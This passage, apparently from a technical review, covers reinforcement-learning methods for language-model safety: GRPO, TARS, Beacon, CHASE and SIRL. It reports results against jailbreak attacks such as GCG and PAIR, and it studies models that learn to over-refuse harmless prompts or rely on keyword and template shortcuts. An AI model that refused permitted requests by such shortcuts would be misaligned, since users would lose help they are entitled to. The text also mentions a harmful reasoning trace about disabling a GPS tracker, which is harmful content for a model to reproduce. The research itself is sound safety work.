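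The 1.5-billion-parameter TARS models also had a better trade-off than Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and than 8-billion-parameter models with circuit breakers, a defence that disrupts a model's internal representations when the model begins to produce harmful content. The paper reports these comparisons mostly as plotted curves, and the few defence rates it prints are for models trained at a λ of 0.5. Under PAIR, among responses that finished their reasoning trace, 94.5% were safe with TARS, compared with 73.0% with supervised fine-tuning.

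The reported GCG results show how an answer can be safe while the reasoning is not. The attack is meant to make the model write a harmful answer in its reasoning trace. Under GCG, only 68.7% of TARS responses closed the trace, compared with 91.9% for supervised fine-tuning. Among the responses that closed it, 92.8% were safe for TARS and 82.7% for supervised fine-tuning. In one response, the TARS model filled its trace with eight steps for disabling the GPS tracker on a rental scooter and then refused the request. When the trace is complete, only the text after it is evaluated, so a response like this counts as a successful defence.

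Reinforcement learning with reasoning beat reinforcement learning without it, but reasoning does not automatically make a model safer. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (Latif, Dailey and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen3 models of four sizes with thinking mode on and off, using the same weights. Thinking raised the share of unsafe answers at every size, by 1.7 to 9.1 percentage points, although the difference for the largest model was not statistically significant. The benefit in TARS therefore probably depends on training the model to reason about safety.

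The length of the TARS model's responses varied with the subject. On Sorry-Bench, a collection of harmful and questionable requests, its reasoning averaged 290 tokens for hate speech and 457 for advice that calls for a qualified professional. Its answers averaged 165 and 609 tokens, respectively. The model did not give the same short response to every request, though length alone does not show that the reasoning affected its decisions.

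Part of the decision to refuse or comply may precede the reasoning. Kim and colleagues examined models' internal representations of GCG attacks and safe XSTest prompts before the models had written any reasoning. The two groups of prompts were farther apart in the model trained with TARS than in those trained with other methods. They suggest that training on helpful reasoning also improves how the model processes the prompt. The comparison used a two-dimensional projection, which can distort distances, so the evidence is only suggestive.

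### What the ablations changed

An ablation removes or replaces one part of a method to see what that part contributes. The main comparisons for TARS were as follows.

| Change to the recipe | Result |
|---|---|
| Harmful prompts and the safety reward only | Reward saturated, responses shortened and refusals spread to harmless prompts |
| Heavier supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning | Worse trade-off, over a narrower range |
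| GRM reward on harmful prompts instead of adding harmless prompts | Similar trade-off, over a narrower range |
| No ambiguous prompts | More refusals at a similar level of safety |
| No reasoning traces | Worse trade-off |

The heavier fine-tuning used a learning rate of 10⁻⁴ and six passes over the data. Kim and colleagues say this made the model too confident in its reasoning and less able to explore. A learning rate of 10⁻⁵, lower than the one in the recipe, gave the worst trade-off of the three, apparently because the model had learned too little from the examples.

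The evidence that light fine-tuning preserved diversity is weaker than the evidence for the result itself. Before reinforcement learning, Kim and colleagues sampled eight responses to each harmless training prompt and recorded the average and best GRM-based rewards. They treat the best reward as a sign of diversity, by analogy with checking whether any of several attempts at a mathematics problem succeeds.

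| Learning rate | Average of 8 | Best of 8 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁵ | 0.893 | 0.947 | 0.054 |
| 3 × 10⁻⁵ (TARS) | 0.912 | 0.950 | 0.038 |
| 10⁻⁴ | 0.849 | 0.912 | 0.064 |

The TARS setting has the highest best score and the highest average, with the smallest gap between the two. By these figures, its responses were better overall and, if anything, less varied in quality. Light fine-tuning may have helped by providing a better starting point rather than by preserving entropy.

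The GRM ablation is the best evidence of what caused the failure. It changed how answers to harmful prompts were scored and produced a trade-off close to that of the mixed recipe. A preference model can score a considered refusal above a curt one, whereas the safety reward gives both the maximum score. This suggests that the main problem in the failed runs was that the reward gave all safe answers the same score. Kim and colleagues still preferred to add harmless prompts, because changing λ then produced a wider range of trade-offs.

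These outcome rewards leave the content of the reasoning trace unchecked, as the scooter response shows. The Moderation API rates the answer, GRM scores the answer given the prompt, and the format score checks only for the markers. Every token in a rollout receives the same advantage. Kim and colleagues nevertheless obtained longer reasoning and fewer needless refusals by changing the starting model, the prompts and the reward for answers. A process reward is therefore not necessary to reduce the problem, though it might reduce it further. Kim and Kumar later compared TARS with a method that uses one.

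### Short answers without more refusals

Lee, Moon and colleagues (2026) tested larger models in *Jev-as-a-Reward*. Jev is a commercial judge that returns the probability that a response is harmful, or that it is a refusal. They used it to train Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO for 300 steps. Neither model writes a separate reasoning trace, so the experiment concerns only answers. The training prompts were 40% harmful, 30% borderline and 30% ordinary instructions.

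On harmful prompts, the reward was 1 minus the probability of harm. On all other prompts, the basic version gave 1 minus the probability of refusal. This penalised needless refusals, so the basic version was not purely a safety reward, but it gave no credit for a good answer. In another version, Lee and colleagues added a helpfulness score for the borderline and ordinary prompts. Each cell in the table gives the results at the end of training for two random seeds. Answer length and win rate are for the 805 ordinary instructions in AlpacaEval, and the win rate is against the model before training.

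| Model and reward | Answer length (tokens) | Win rate (%) | XSTest refusals (%) | Hard OR-Bench refusals (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama before training | 444 | – | 8.0 | 28.7 |
| Llama, basic reward | 183 / 283 | 22.7 / 34.1 | 6.0 / 7.2 | 25.6 / 15.7 |
| Llama, helpfulness added | 316 / 307 | 59.4 / 53.2 | 6.8 / 8.0 | 42.8 / 22.9 |
| Qwen before training | 432 | – | 8.4 | 17.9 |
| Qwen, basic reward | 171 / 221 | 16.8 / 19.7 | 10.0 / 20.8 | 47.8 / 76.9 |
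| Qwen, helpfulness added | 301 / 297 | 44.1 / 46.5 | 24.4 / 10.4 | 70.2 / 26.6 |

The basic reward made answers to ordinary instructions much shorter in all four runs. A brief reply that is not a refusal scores as well as a thorough one under this reward, so training did not push the policy to keep its answers thorough.

Llama refused slightly fewer safe prompts even as its answers shortened, while Qwen refused more, so short responses are not a reliable sign of over-refusal. Adding the helpfulness score raised the win rate substantially for both models. It also made answers longer, though one Llama seed averaged only 307 tokens with the score and 283 without it. The score did not reliably prevent refusals, and one Qwen run that used it refused 70.2% of the hard OR-Bench prompts. Lee and colleagues list over-refusal on borderline prompts as an open problem.

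Adding the helpfulness score did not clearly make the models less safe. HarmBench attacks on Llama succeeded 28.7% of the time before training, 4.0% and 15.3% after training with the basic reward, and 1.7% and 3.3% with helpfulness added. On Qwen the effect varied by seed, with success rates of 5.3% and 4.7% under the basic reward and 2.7% and 11.7% with helpfulness added. Lee and colleagues did not report policy entropy, so one cannot tell from the shorter answers whether it collapsed.

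### A run that hardly changed the model

A mixed set of prompts and a helpfulness reward do not guarantee that GRPO will improve safety. Latif and colleagues used both on VibeThinker-3B, a small reasoning model, with 800 harmful prompts and 200 harmless ones. Their reward for harmful prompts also covered the reasoning. A judge graded the harmfulness of the answer and the trace from 1 to 5, and the reward was

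r = 0.75 × (5 − answer grade)/4 + 0.25 × (5 − trace grade)/4.

Under this dense outcome reward, a complete refusal after a fully harmful trace still earns 0.75.

After training, the judge rated 15.2% of responses unsafe, almost the same as the original 15.4%. The model also solved ten fewer of 200 mathematics problems. Evolution strategies, which test random changes to the model's weights and move towards those that score well, reduced the unsafe share to 9.9% when combined with a penalty for moving far from the original weights. That method used different prompts and a different amount of sampling, so the comparison does not show that GRPO itself caused the weaker result.

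GRPO may have had little to learn from, because a group of equally safe rollouts provides no signal and the starting model was already safe on most harmful prompts. When Latif and colleagues sampled it once on each of the 800 prompts, it gave 583 safe answers. They also added a safety instruction during training, which probably made safe answers even more common. The experiment did not test for blanket refusal, because it included no separate benchmark of harmless requests such as XSTest.

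### Formatting and keyword shortcuts

A safety reward can encourage shortcuts other than refusing everything. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) describe two in *DeShortcut-Align*. A lexical shortcut makes the model refuse because of words such as "exploit" or "vulnerability", whatever the user intends. A formatting shortcut makes safe behaviour depend on the chat template, the standard text and role markers that software places around a user's message.

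Liu and colleagues used GRPO to train DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a smaller model that learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1's outputs. The defence success rate rose from 46.4% to 99.9%, but the average refusal rate on three sets of harmless prompts rose from 1.7% to 74.3%. Removing the chat template from the harmful prompts lowered defence success by an average of 6.5 points, so some of the apparent safety depended on formatting. With a 14-billion-parameter model, refusals of harmless prompts rose from 3.0% to 42.3%, and removing the template lowered defence success by 11.7 points.

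To counter the lexical shortcut, Liu and colleagues masked each word of a harmful prompt in turn and measured how much the probability of refusal changed. GPT-4o then wrote harmless requests containing the most influential words, and a helpfulness reward penalised the model for refusing them. This extends the use of ambiguous prompts in TARS by choosing words that trigger the model's refusals.

To counter the formatting shortcut, the researchers blocked the model's attention to the chat template and trained it to give the same safe response as before. With both remedies, the 7-billion-parameter model refused 31.0% of harmless prompts and lost 3.6 points when the template was removed. Defence success fell slightly, to 97.1%. Without the harmless requests, refusals returned to 70.0%. Without the training on blocked templates, refusals stayed low at 28.7%, but the loss from removing the template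 rose to 12.9 points. Better prompts and a helpfulness reward reduced over-refusal but did not remove the dependence on formatting.

Liu and colleagues also tracked the shortcuts during an ordinary GRPO run. During the first 40 steps, reward, over-refusal and dependence on the template all increased. From step 40 to step 100, dependence on the template declined while over-refusal kept rising, which they interpret as a shift from relying on formatting to relying on keywords. Another possible explanation is that a model that refuses nearly everything will refuse with or without the template. After about 100 steps, the reward was close to 1 and the training signal was so weak that it could do little to correct the refusals the model had already learned.

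## When every sampled answer gets the same safety score

GRPO gets no training signal from a group of rollouts that all score the same. This is why the signal faded at the end of Liu and colleagues' run, when the model refused nearly everything. The signal also disappears when a policy gives a harmful answer every time, which is more serious because the behaviour still has to change.

### Eight rollouts and a binary score

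Suppose a judge scores each of eight rollouts 1 if it is safe and 0 if it is not. If seven are safe, the mean is 0.875 and the standard deviation is 0.33, so each safe rollout has an advantage of +0.38 and the unsafe one has −2.65. The advantages for other groups are as follows.

| Safe rollouts out of eight | Advantage of each safe rollout | Advantage of each unsafe rollout |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0 | – |
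| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 4 | +1 | −1 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 0 | – | 0 |

GRPO gives the rarer outcome the larger advantage, so it strongly reinforces a lone safe answer among seven unsafe ones. The squared advantages add up to eight in every mixed group and to zero when all eight answers get the same score, so the signal disappears abruptly instead of fading as the group becomes more uniform.

He, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Advantage Collapse in Group Relative Policy Optimization*, measured how often uniform groups reduce all advantages to zero in mathematics training. They call this advantage collapse and report that it was complete in 28–45% of training batches. Across 245 runs, the rate of collapse early in training explained about 62% of the variation in final accuracy. But the runs also differed in model size and problem difficulty, and a weak model on hard problems would have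 both more uniform groups and lower accuracy.

Advantage collapse can occur without entropy collapse, because eight harmful answers can differ in wording and content and still all score 0. The reward then has no effect on the update for that prompt, and only the KL penalty and the entropy bonus still act, if the training uses them. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) found that the KL penalty dominated the updates on 190 mathematics problems for which 512 samples had either all succeeded or all failed.

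A reward for helpfulness can fail in the same way. If a policy refuses a harmless question in all eight rollouts and every refusal scores 0, GRPO cannot correct the over-refusal.

### How often safety groups are uniform

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking GRPO for Large Reasoning Model Safety Alignment*, studied the problem in safety training. If a policy gives a safe response to a prompt with probability p, and GRPO samples G independent responses, the chance that the group contains both safe and unsafe ones is

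P = 1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G.

With eight rollouts, the chance that the scores differ is 99% when p is 0.5, 57% when p is 0.1 and 8% when p is 0.01. Using 64 rollouts, as *DeepSeekMath* did, would raise the last figure to 47% but require eight times as much sampling.

In a preliminary study, Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1 models on harmful prompts with a binary safety reward. In half of the groups of eight sampled responses, every response was unsafe. The models probably handled some prompts well and almost always failed on others. If every prompt had the same chance of a safe response, that chance would be about 8%.

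### What an entropy bonus does when every answer is unsafe

On difficult harmful prompts, the share of unsafe responses stayed high during GRPO training while those responses became more varied. Chen and colleagues measured this variety as semantic entropy, the spread of responses over different meanings, rather than token entropy. They attribute the increase to the entropy bonus, which continues to affect training after the reward no longer does.

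Their theorem concerns a prompt for which every response within the policy's reach is unsafe and earns the same reward. Let p(y) be the policy's probability for a response y and q(y) the reference model's. With all advantages at zero, what remains of the objective is

−λ_KL Σ p log(p/q) − λ_H Σ p log p,

where λ_KL and λ_H are the weights of the KL penalty and the entropy bonus. The distribution that maximises this is

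p(y) ∝ q(y)^α, with α = λ_KL / (λ_KL + λ_H).

When both weights are positive, α lies between 0 and 1, and raising the probabilities to that power brings them closer together. Suppose four unsafe responses have reference probabilities of 0.81, 0.09, 0.09 and 0.01. With equal weights, α is 0.5, and the probabilities become 0.56, 0.19, 0.19 and 0.06. The entropy rises from 0.65 to 1.12 nats, but every response is still unsafe. All four probabilities would end at 0.25 without the KL penalty, and the policy would return to the reference if the entropy bonus were removed instead.

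The theorem describes where training ends if the policy can take any distribution over these responses and nothing else affects it. In a real network, training on other prompts also changes the policy, perhaps towards refusal. The theorem also assumes that the policy cannot reach a safe response. Chen and colleagues note that an entropy bonus does not inherently favour unsafe responses.

If the 1% response in the example were a refusal, the same bonus would help by raising its probability to 6%. The chance that a group of eight contains both refusals and harmful responses would rise from 8% to 40%, and GRPO could then reinforce the refusal. Keeping entropy high therefore helps only if exploration reaches responses that the reward scores differently, since otherwise the model just produces a wider variety of harmful responses.

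A bonus works less well on reasoning traces than in this small example. *Correlation-Aware Exploration for Long-Trace Reasoning* (2026) argues that a bonus that is harmless for short outputs directs a growing share of exploration to irrelevant text when traces run to thousands of tokens. In its experiments, a coefficient of 0.05 destabilised training. *Revisiting Entropy Regularization* (2025) found that 0.1 was too large, as accuracy dropped suddenly and length rose sharply.

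Chen and colleagues set both the bonus coefficient and the KL coefficient to 1.0. Implementations scale these terms differently, so the values are not strictly comparable, but the bonus may have been unusually strong. None of their ablations removes it, so its role in the observed diversification is unproven. Ordinary GRPO updates could also have contributed, since penalising a common unsafe response in a mixed group moves probability to other responses, including other unsafe ones.

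### Adding safe examples to GRPO

Beacon, the remedy Chen and colleagues propose, adds supervised learning to GRPO. For each harmful prompt, the policy also learns to reproduce a safe reference response, including its reasoning trace. The supervised learning works even when all eight rollouts are unsafe, because it does not depend on comparing them.

Beacon also ranks rollouts by advantage, pairs the highest with the lowest, the second highest with the second lowest and so on, and trains on the three pairs out of four with the largest gaps. The reward on harmful prompts is a safety score. On harmless prompts, it is the lower of the safety score and the average of the safety, utility and honesty scores. Each score covers the reasoning and the answer together, so this is a dense outcome reward. A KL penalty on harmless prompts keeps the policy close to the original model.

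The table gives results for two models. The average error combines the rates of harmful responses on three benchmarks with the refusal rate on safe XSTest prompts. ThinkSafe is a supervised method that supplies Beacon's training data and reference responses.

| Training | Qwen3-8B, average error (%) | Qwen3-8B, XSTest refusals (%) | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B, average error (%) | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B, XSTest refusals (%) |
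|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.6 | 0.4 | 39.1 | 0.4 |
| GRPO | 15.5 | 2.0 | 16.1 | 25.6 |
| ThinkSafe | 4.5 | 1.2 | 19.1 | 1.6 |
| Beacon | 1.9 | 1.2 | 6.3 | 0.4 |

On Qwen3-8B, supervised training alone produced most of the improvement. On the DeepSeek model, Beacon did much better than either GRPO or ThinkSafe. After GRPO, that model still gave harmful responses 18.8% of the time on HarmBench and refused a quarter of the safe XSTest prompts, so one run can produce both over-refusal and harmful answers.

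On Qwen3-8B, Chen and colleagues also tried three general methods for handling uniform groups or unstable advantages. One was *NGRPO* (2025), which aims to learn from groups whose answers are all wrong. The three methods had average errors of 16.1 to 16.5%, slightly worse than ordinary GRPO.

The ablations only partly support the explanation that the reference responses supply the missing signal. With pair selection alone, 24% of rollouts for harmful prompts were safe, and adding the reference responses raised this to 50%. But a version of Beacon with its other three parts and no reference responses also reached 50%. The printed averages also need some caution, because one variant has an average error of 2.36% even though its XSTest refusal rate of 14.4% would alone contribute 3.6 points to an average over four benchmarks.

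### CHASE and the value of rare refusals

Markasserithodi, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *CHASE*, ran into the same difficulty with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They used GRPO to train an attacker model to reword harmful requests so that Llama would answer them. They then trained Llama on about 800 original requests, which it already refused, and about 800 successful rewrites, which it answered. Any harmful compliance scored 0. A refusal scored

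0.55 + 0.45Q,

where Q rates its quality from 0 to 1, including how well it redirects the user to safe information.

In most groups of six responses to the rewrites, every response scored zero. The refusal rate on the rewrites still rose from 0% to 48%. A single refusal in a group of six has an advantage of about +2.2, so a policy that seldom refuses can still learn from the few groups that contain a refusal. Training on the original requests may also have carried over to the rewrites.

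Markasserithodi and colleagues also report a near-zero signal on the original requests, but this does not follow from their reward, which scores refusals between 0.55 and 1 depending on their quality. Dividing by the standard deviation magnifies even small differences between these scores.

Because the refusals were still inconsistent, the researchers added a supervised stage. They sampled many responses from the GRPO-trained model at a high temperature and kept the best refusal for each rewrite. When the model produced none, another model wrote one. They mixed these examples with refusals of the original requests and helpful answers to ordinary instructions.

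After both stages, a combined measure of how often, how convincingly and how specifically the model gave harmful answers fell from 0.479 to 0.272, averaged over five kinds of attack not used in training. Markasserithodi and colleagues do not report a refusal rate for the original rewrites after the supervised stage, so there is no direct comparison with the 48%. They also did not test supervised training without GRPO.

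The final model refused none of 100 ordinary instructions, but it complied with only 44.4% of the safe XSTest prompts. It complied with 8% of the prompts about safe contexts such as games. Many of the attacker's rewrites used fictional settings, and the model seems to have learned to refuse prompts because of the setting itself. Its score on MT-Bench, a test of general conversation, fell from 7.42 to 5.50.

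### Other ways to create a difference

A graded score can separate responses that would get the same binary score. CHASE graded refusals but gave every harmful answer 0, so groups containing only harmful answers still received identical scores. The TARS reward falls as the harm rating rises, and the Jev judge used by Lee and colleagues returns a probability, so both can rank harmful answers.

However, GRPO enlarges small differences in graded scores. If seven equally harmful answers score 0.10 and an eighth scores 0.12 because of noise in the judge, the eighth gets an advantage of +2.65, the same as the only safe answer in a group of eight would get under binary scoring. Neither Chen and colleagues nor Markasserithodi and colleagues compared binary and graded scores while keeping the rest of the training the same.

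When every answer in a group gets the same score, He and colleagues add invented scores when calculating the group's mean and standard deviation. In their mathematics experiments, this raised accuracy by 4 to 6 points. With one invented score, eight unsafe answers would each have an advantage of −0.35, which would discourage those answers without showing the policy a safe one. Eight safe answers would each have an advantage of +0.35, which would reinforce a stock refusal if that was what the policy had sampled.

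Another option is to leave out uniform groups. *DAPO* (2025) does this in mathematics by sampling more prompts until every prompt in the batch has both right and wrong answers, and Wang and colleagues filter by reward variance in RAGEN-2. Filtering also keeps an entropy bonus from acting on the omitted groups. But *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) points out that filtering discards hard prompts without solving them, and proposes sampling more answers to those prompts instead.

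*Large Reasoning Models Learn Better Alignment from Flawed Thinking* (2025) also uses filtering in safety training, dropping prompts whose rollouts are all bad or all good. It starts some rollouts with flawed reasoning (unsafe for harmful prompts, overcautious for harmless ones) and trains the model to recover. This could produce both good and bad rollouts on prompts that the model would otherwise always handle well.

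*SAVeR²* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) selects prompts before reinforcement learning begins. It discards those the model already handles well, favours moderately difficult ones and keeps a few harder ones. Training on these prompts was stable, whereas a run on randomly chosen prompts did not converge.

SAVeR² also rewards the reasoning, which can distinguish rollouts whose answers are equally safe. For example, eight refusals would get different scores if only some of the traces identified what was wrong with the request. GPT-4o scores whether the reasoning assesses safety, whether the reasoning and answer are free of harmful content, whether they agree with each other, and whether the answer is useful. SAVeR² adds these scores, so its reward is also a dense outcome reward.

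Sun and colleagues tested the effect on a 7-billion-parameter model with a benchmark that assesses both the reasoning and the answer. The full method scored 78.0, compared with 52.1 without the reward for assessing safety in the reasoning and 47.9 without the reward for consistency. They did not report how often all the answers in a group got the same score or whether policy entropy changed, so it is unclear whether the gains came from having fewer such groups.

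Some step-level rewards disappear when the outcome reward does. Prakash and Buvanesh (2025), in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, trained a small model to find paths through a graph, a task it never solved at first. Two methods for crediting individual steps and one for encouraging diverse attempts all failed. The step-level methods estimate a step's value from how often continuations succeed, so when none succeed, every step gets the same value. A judge that reads the reasoning directly would not have this limitation.

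Adding easier graphs to the training data let the model learn the task with an ordinary outcome reward, but only if those graphs required the same skill. When the easier graphs had just two branches, the model learned to explore only two. The equivalent in safety training would be adding harmful prompts that the model sometimes refuses and that require the same judgement as those it always answers.

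Rewards for reasoning also did not prevent over-refusal in SAVeR². Before safety training, the 7-billion-parameter model refused an average of 4.7% of harmless prompts across three tests. After training that left out harmless prompts resembling harmful ones, it refused 47.7%. Including such prompts, and rewarding the model for recognising them as harmless and answering them well, reduced the figure to 22.3%.

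## What entropy measurements reveal about safe and templated responses

A well-trained model should have low entropy on clearly harmful prompts, at least in its choice between refusing and complying. Once a policy reliably refuses to explain how to build a bomb, exploring other answers has no benefit, and high entropy in this choice would mean that it sometimes complies. This kind of certainty is hard to tell apart from a habit of refusing every prompt.

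### Certainty at reflection words

*Beyond SFT* (Jia, Baracaldo and Liu, 2025) measured entropy in a reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, before and after safety training. The model was unsafe before this training. It scored 0.35 out of 1 on the deception questions in AttaQ, a set of adversarial questions, while an ordinary instruction-following model of the same size and architecture scored 0.91. The reasoning model's scores were even lower when the grader read the reasoning trace as well as the answer.

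Jia and colleagues trained the model in two ways on prompts from STAR-1, a safety dataset derived from DeepSeek-R1. One was supervised fine-tuning on the dataset's reasoning and answers, and the other was reinforcement learning with REINFORCE++, in which a preference model scored responses the model wrote itself. Like GRPO, REINFORCE++ doesn't use the separate value model that PPO requires. The paper's formula gives a single reward to the reasoning and answer together, but its text also mentions token-level reward signals, so it is unclear whether the reasoning tokens were scored separately.

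The table gives the results for this model and for Qwen3-8B in thinking mode. AIME 2024 is a mathematics competition, and GPQA-Diamond is a set of graduate-level science questions.

| Model and training | AttaQ | AIR-Bench | AIME 2024 (%) | GPQA-Diamond (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek distilled 7B, before | 0.37 | 0.26 | 46.3 | 49.2 |
| Supervised on STAR-1 | 0.76 | 0.59 | 46.9 | 47.5 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.78 | 0.66 | 49.5 | 49.7 |
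| Qwen3-8B, before | 0.73 | 0.40 | 74.2 | 59.5 |
| Supervised on STAR-1 | 0.78 | 0.51 | 74.7 | 59.8 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.81 | 0.58 | 75.2 | 58.3 |

Jia and colleagues compared entropy using teacher forcing, in which a model reads a fixed text instead of writing its own, and the researcher records the probabilities it assigns at each position. They ran the original 7-billion-parameter model and both trained versions over passages of reflection that the original had written on AttaQ and AIME questions. They then averaged the entropy at four words that often mark a change of direction: "wait", "hmm", "but" and "alternatively".

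| Version of the model | Unsafe prompts (bits) | Mathematics (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Before safety training | 0.24 | 3.12 |
| Supervised | 0.12 | 2.73 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.09 | 3.00 |

Two to the power of the entropy in bits gives the effective number of options. On mathematics, the model had 8.7 options at these words before training, 6.6 after supervised training and 8.0 after reinforcement learning. On unsafe prompts, the number fell from 1.18 before training to 1.09 after supervised training and 1.06 after reinforcement learning. Jia and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning suppresses exploration on unsafe prompts and preserves it on mathematics.

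The figures show that safety training can lower entropy on one kind of prompt and leave it nearly unchanged on another, but they are weaker evidence about why the model became safer. The original model was already close to certain at these words on unsafe prompts, with entropy thirteen times lower than on mathematics, yet it was still unsafe. Entropy also does not indicate which continuation a model finds most likely. Because the original model wrote all the passages, the trained versions may seldom generate anything like them.

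The link between entropy and mathematical ability is weak too. Jia and colleagues associate the supervised model's lower entropy on AIME problems with poorer reasoning, but the model's accuracy on AIME 2024 rose slightly, from 46.3% to 46.9%. Accuracy dropped most clearly on GPQA-Diamond, but they give no entropy figures for that benchmark. All the entropy figures come from one model, and they give no error range for the difference between 0.12 and 0.09.

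The safety scores do not measure over-refusal. On AIR-Bench, which covers 314 kinds of risk, the score is the share of requests that GPT-4o judges the model to have refused, so a model that refused everything would score 1. The AIME and GPQA results rule out blanket refusal, but mathematics and science questions seldom resemble harmful requests, and none of the reported benchmarks tests harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. Jia and colleagues list other limits. They trained no model larger than 8 billion parameters, ran no targeted adversarial attacks and relied on an existing reward model that may be biased.

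### Confidence as the reward

Shen, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Instincts*, went further and made low entropy the reward. They had noticed that models with ordinary safety training are more confident when they refuse a harmful request than when they comply. Their method, SIRL (Safety Instincts Reinforcement Learning), gives a response o to a prompt q the reward

r = −H̄(o|q),

where H̄ is the average token entropy over the response.

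Training doesn't use a judge or reward model to score responses. GRPO samples four responses per prompt and reinforces those with lower entropy than the others, which reverses the usual entropy bonus. The prompts came from a publicly available safety dataset, whose labels and responses were not used. The number of prompts is given as 15,000 in the abstract but 20,000 in an appendix. The reported models trained for 30 steps with a batch size of 512, which is consistent with the lower number.

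The table shows average token entropies across 1,000 jailbreak attempts (prompts designed to get round a model's refusals) and the average defence success rate across 20 kinds of jailbreak before and after SIRL.

| Model | Entropy, safe responses | Entropy, harmful responses | Defence before (%) | Defence after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.48 | 1.16 | 84.3 | 99.1 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.67 | 1.16 | 95.6 | 100.0 |
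| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.91 | 1.41 | 84.7 | 98.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.65 | 1.02 | 82.8 | 99.9 |

Reinforcement learning with a separate safety reward model reached only 87.8 to 96.0% on the same four models. Two control runs on Llama-3.1-8B support the idea that entropy provides the useful training signal. Rewarding high entropy lowered the defence success rate from 84.3% to 72.1%, and random rewards left it almost unchanged at 85.2%.

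Shen and colleagues claim a defence success rate of over 89% against more than 20 attacks, including adaptive ones. The averages in the table are higher because those attacks were prepared on another model and then transferred to the trained ones. An adaptive attack searches for prompts that work on the trained model itself. The hardest of these, RandomSearch, lowered the Qwen models' rate to between 71% and 89%, while the two Llama models resisted it completely.

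Shen and colleagues suggest that refusals have lower entropy because safety training concentrates probability on a small set of refusal templates. In their data, words such as "I cannot" had the lowest entropy, and words such as "Sure" and "Here" had the highest. On this account, SIRL works by strengthening the templates. In all six of the paper's sample exchanges, the trained model answers with a one-sentence refusal and an offer to help with something else.

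SIRL can reward a stock refusal more than a reasoned one, whereas a safety classifier would score them equally. For example, if the four sampled responses are a stock refusal with an entropy of 0.4, a reasoned refusal with 0.6 and two harmful answers with 1.0 and 1.2, their advantages are +1.26, +0.63, −0.63 and −1.26. Both refusals become more likely, but the stock refusal gets twice the advantage. This works well if the only aim is to withhold harmful content, but poorly if the response should also redirect the user or explain the decision.

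### When the confident response is wrong

If the harmful answers in that example had entropies of 0.4 and 0.6 and the refusals had 1.0 and 1.2, the same rule would reinforce the harmful answers, and SIRL has no other information to correct this. Safe responses have lower entropy on average, which makes such reversals less common, but the two distributions overlap. Their averages differed by 0.58 to 1.02 standard deviations, depending on the model. If both were normal with equal spread, a randomly chosen safe response would have lower entropy than a randomly chosen harmful one about 66 to 76% of the time. Those figures pool responses to many prompts, while GRPO compares responses to the same prompt, so the error rate during training could be higher or lower.

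Training still improved safety, probably because the errors partly cancel out over thousands of comparisons. This requires a model that is usually more confident in its safe responses than in its unsafe ones. All four models already withstood at least 82.8% of the attacks before SIRL, and Shen and colleagues did not try it on a model with weak initial safety. The distilled DeepSeek model that Jia and colleagues studied would be a hard case, because it was often unsafe and was nearly certain when choosing reflection words on unsafe prompts.

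A confident response can also be wrong because it refuses a harmless request. Shen and colleagues ran no over-refusal benchmark, but they note that mathematics accuracy rose early in training and later declined as the models became more conservative and occasionally refused benign questions. They report results from step 30 because further training added little safety and increased the risk of over-refusal.

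The strength of the KL penalty affected this trade-off. With the usual coefficient of 0.001, Llama-3.1-8B reached a defence success rate of 99.1% and kept its general abilities. Lowering the coefficient to 0.0001 raised the rate to 99.7%, but scores fell by 5.6 points on BBH, a set of reasoning tasks, and by 3.7 on the programming test HumanEval. Shen and colleagues suspect the model overfitted to refusal patterns. A coefficient of 0.01 limited the rate to 93.6%.

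At step 30, the models still handled ordinary requests well. Their win rates on AlpacaEval were between 47.7% and 51.9%, where 50% means parity with the model before training. These win rates don't show how the models treat harmless prompts that sound harmful, such as those in XSTest. Rewarding confidence would encourage the models to refuse these prompts whenever refusal is the more practised response.

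### Variety within a prompt and differences between prompts

Neither experiment tested whether the text of a response depends on the prompt. In the RAGEN-2 experiments on agents, Wang and colleagues separated this question from entropy with a standard identity from information theory:

H(Z) = H(Z|X) + I(X;Z).

Here X is the prompt and Z is the model's reasoning. H(Z) is the entropy of the reasoning pooled over all prompts, and H(Z|X) is the average entropy of the reasoning for a single prompt. I(X;Z) is the mutual information, which measures how much can be learned about the prompt from the reasoning.

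Suppose there are four equally common prompts, and the model answers each with one of eight equally likely texts. The entropy within each prompt is log₂ 8, or 3 bits. If all four prompts share the same eight texts, the pooled entropy is also 3 bits and the mutual information is zero, because the text doesn't help identify the prompt. If each prompt has its own eight texts, there are 32 in all, so the pooled entropy is 5 bits and the mutual information is 2 bits, which is exactly enough to identify which of the four prompts was used.

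The table also includes a mixed case, in which the model uses a prompt's own eight texts half the time and eight shared texts the other half.

| Texts for the four prompts | Entropy within a prompt (bits) | Mutual information (bits) | Pooled entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same eight for all | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Eight of its own for each | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| Half own, half shared | 4 | 1 | 5 |

When a policy moves from the second row to the third, it begins to rely on templates and its mutual information halves. Its entropy within each prompt rises from 3 bits to 4, which would look like healthier exploration in the usual training log. Wang and colleagues prove more generally that if a share α of the reasoning comes from a source that does not depend on the prompt, at most a fraction 1 − α of the original mutual information remains.

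The identity also applies to the decision to refuse or comply. Suppose half of the prompts are harmful and half are harmless.

| Policy | Entropy within a prompt (bits) | Mutual information (bits) | Pooled entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses harmful prompts, answers harmless ones | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Refuses everything | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Refuses or answers at random | 1 | 0 | 1 |

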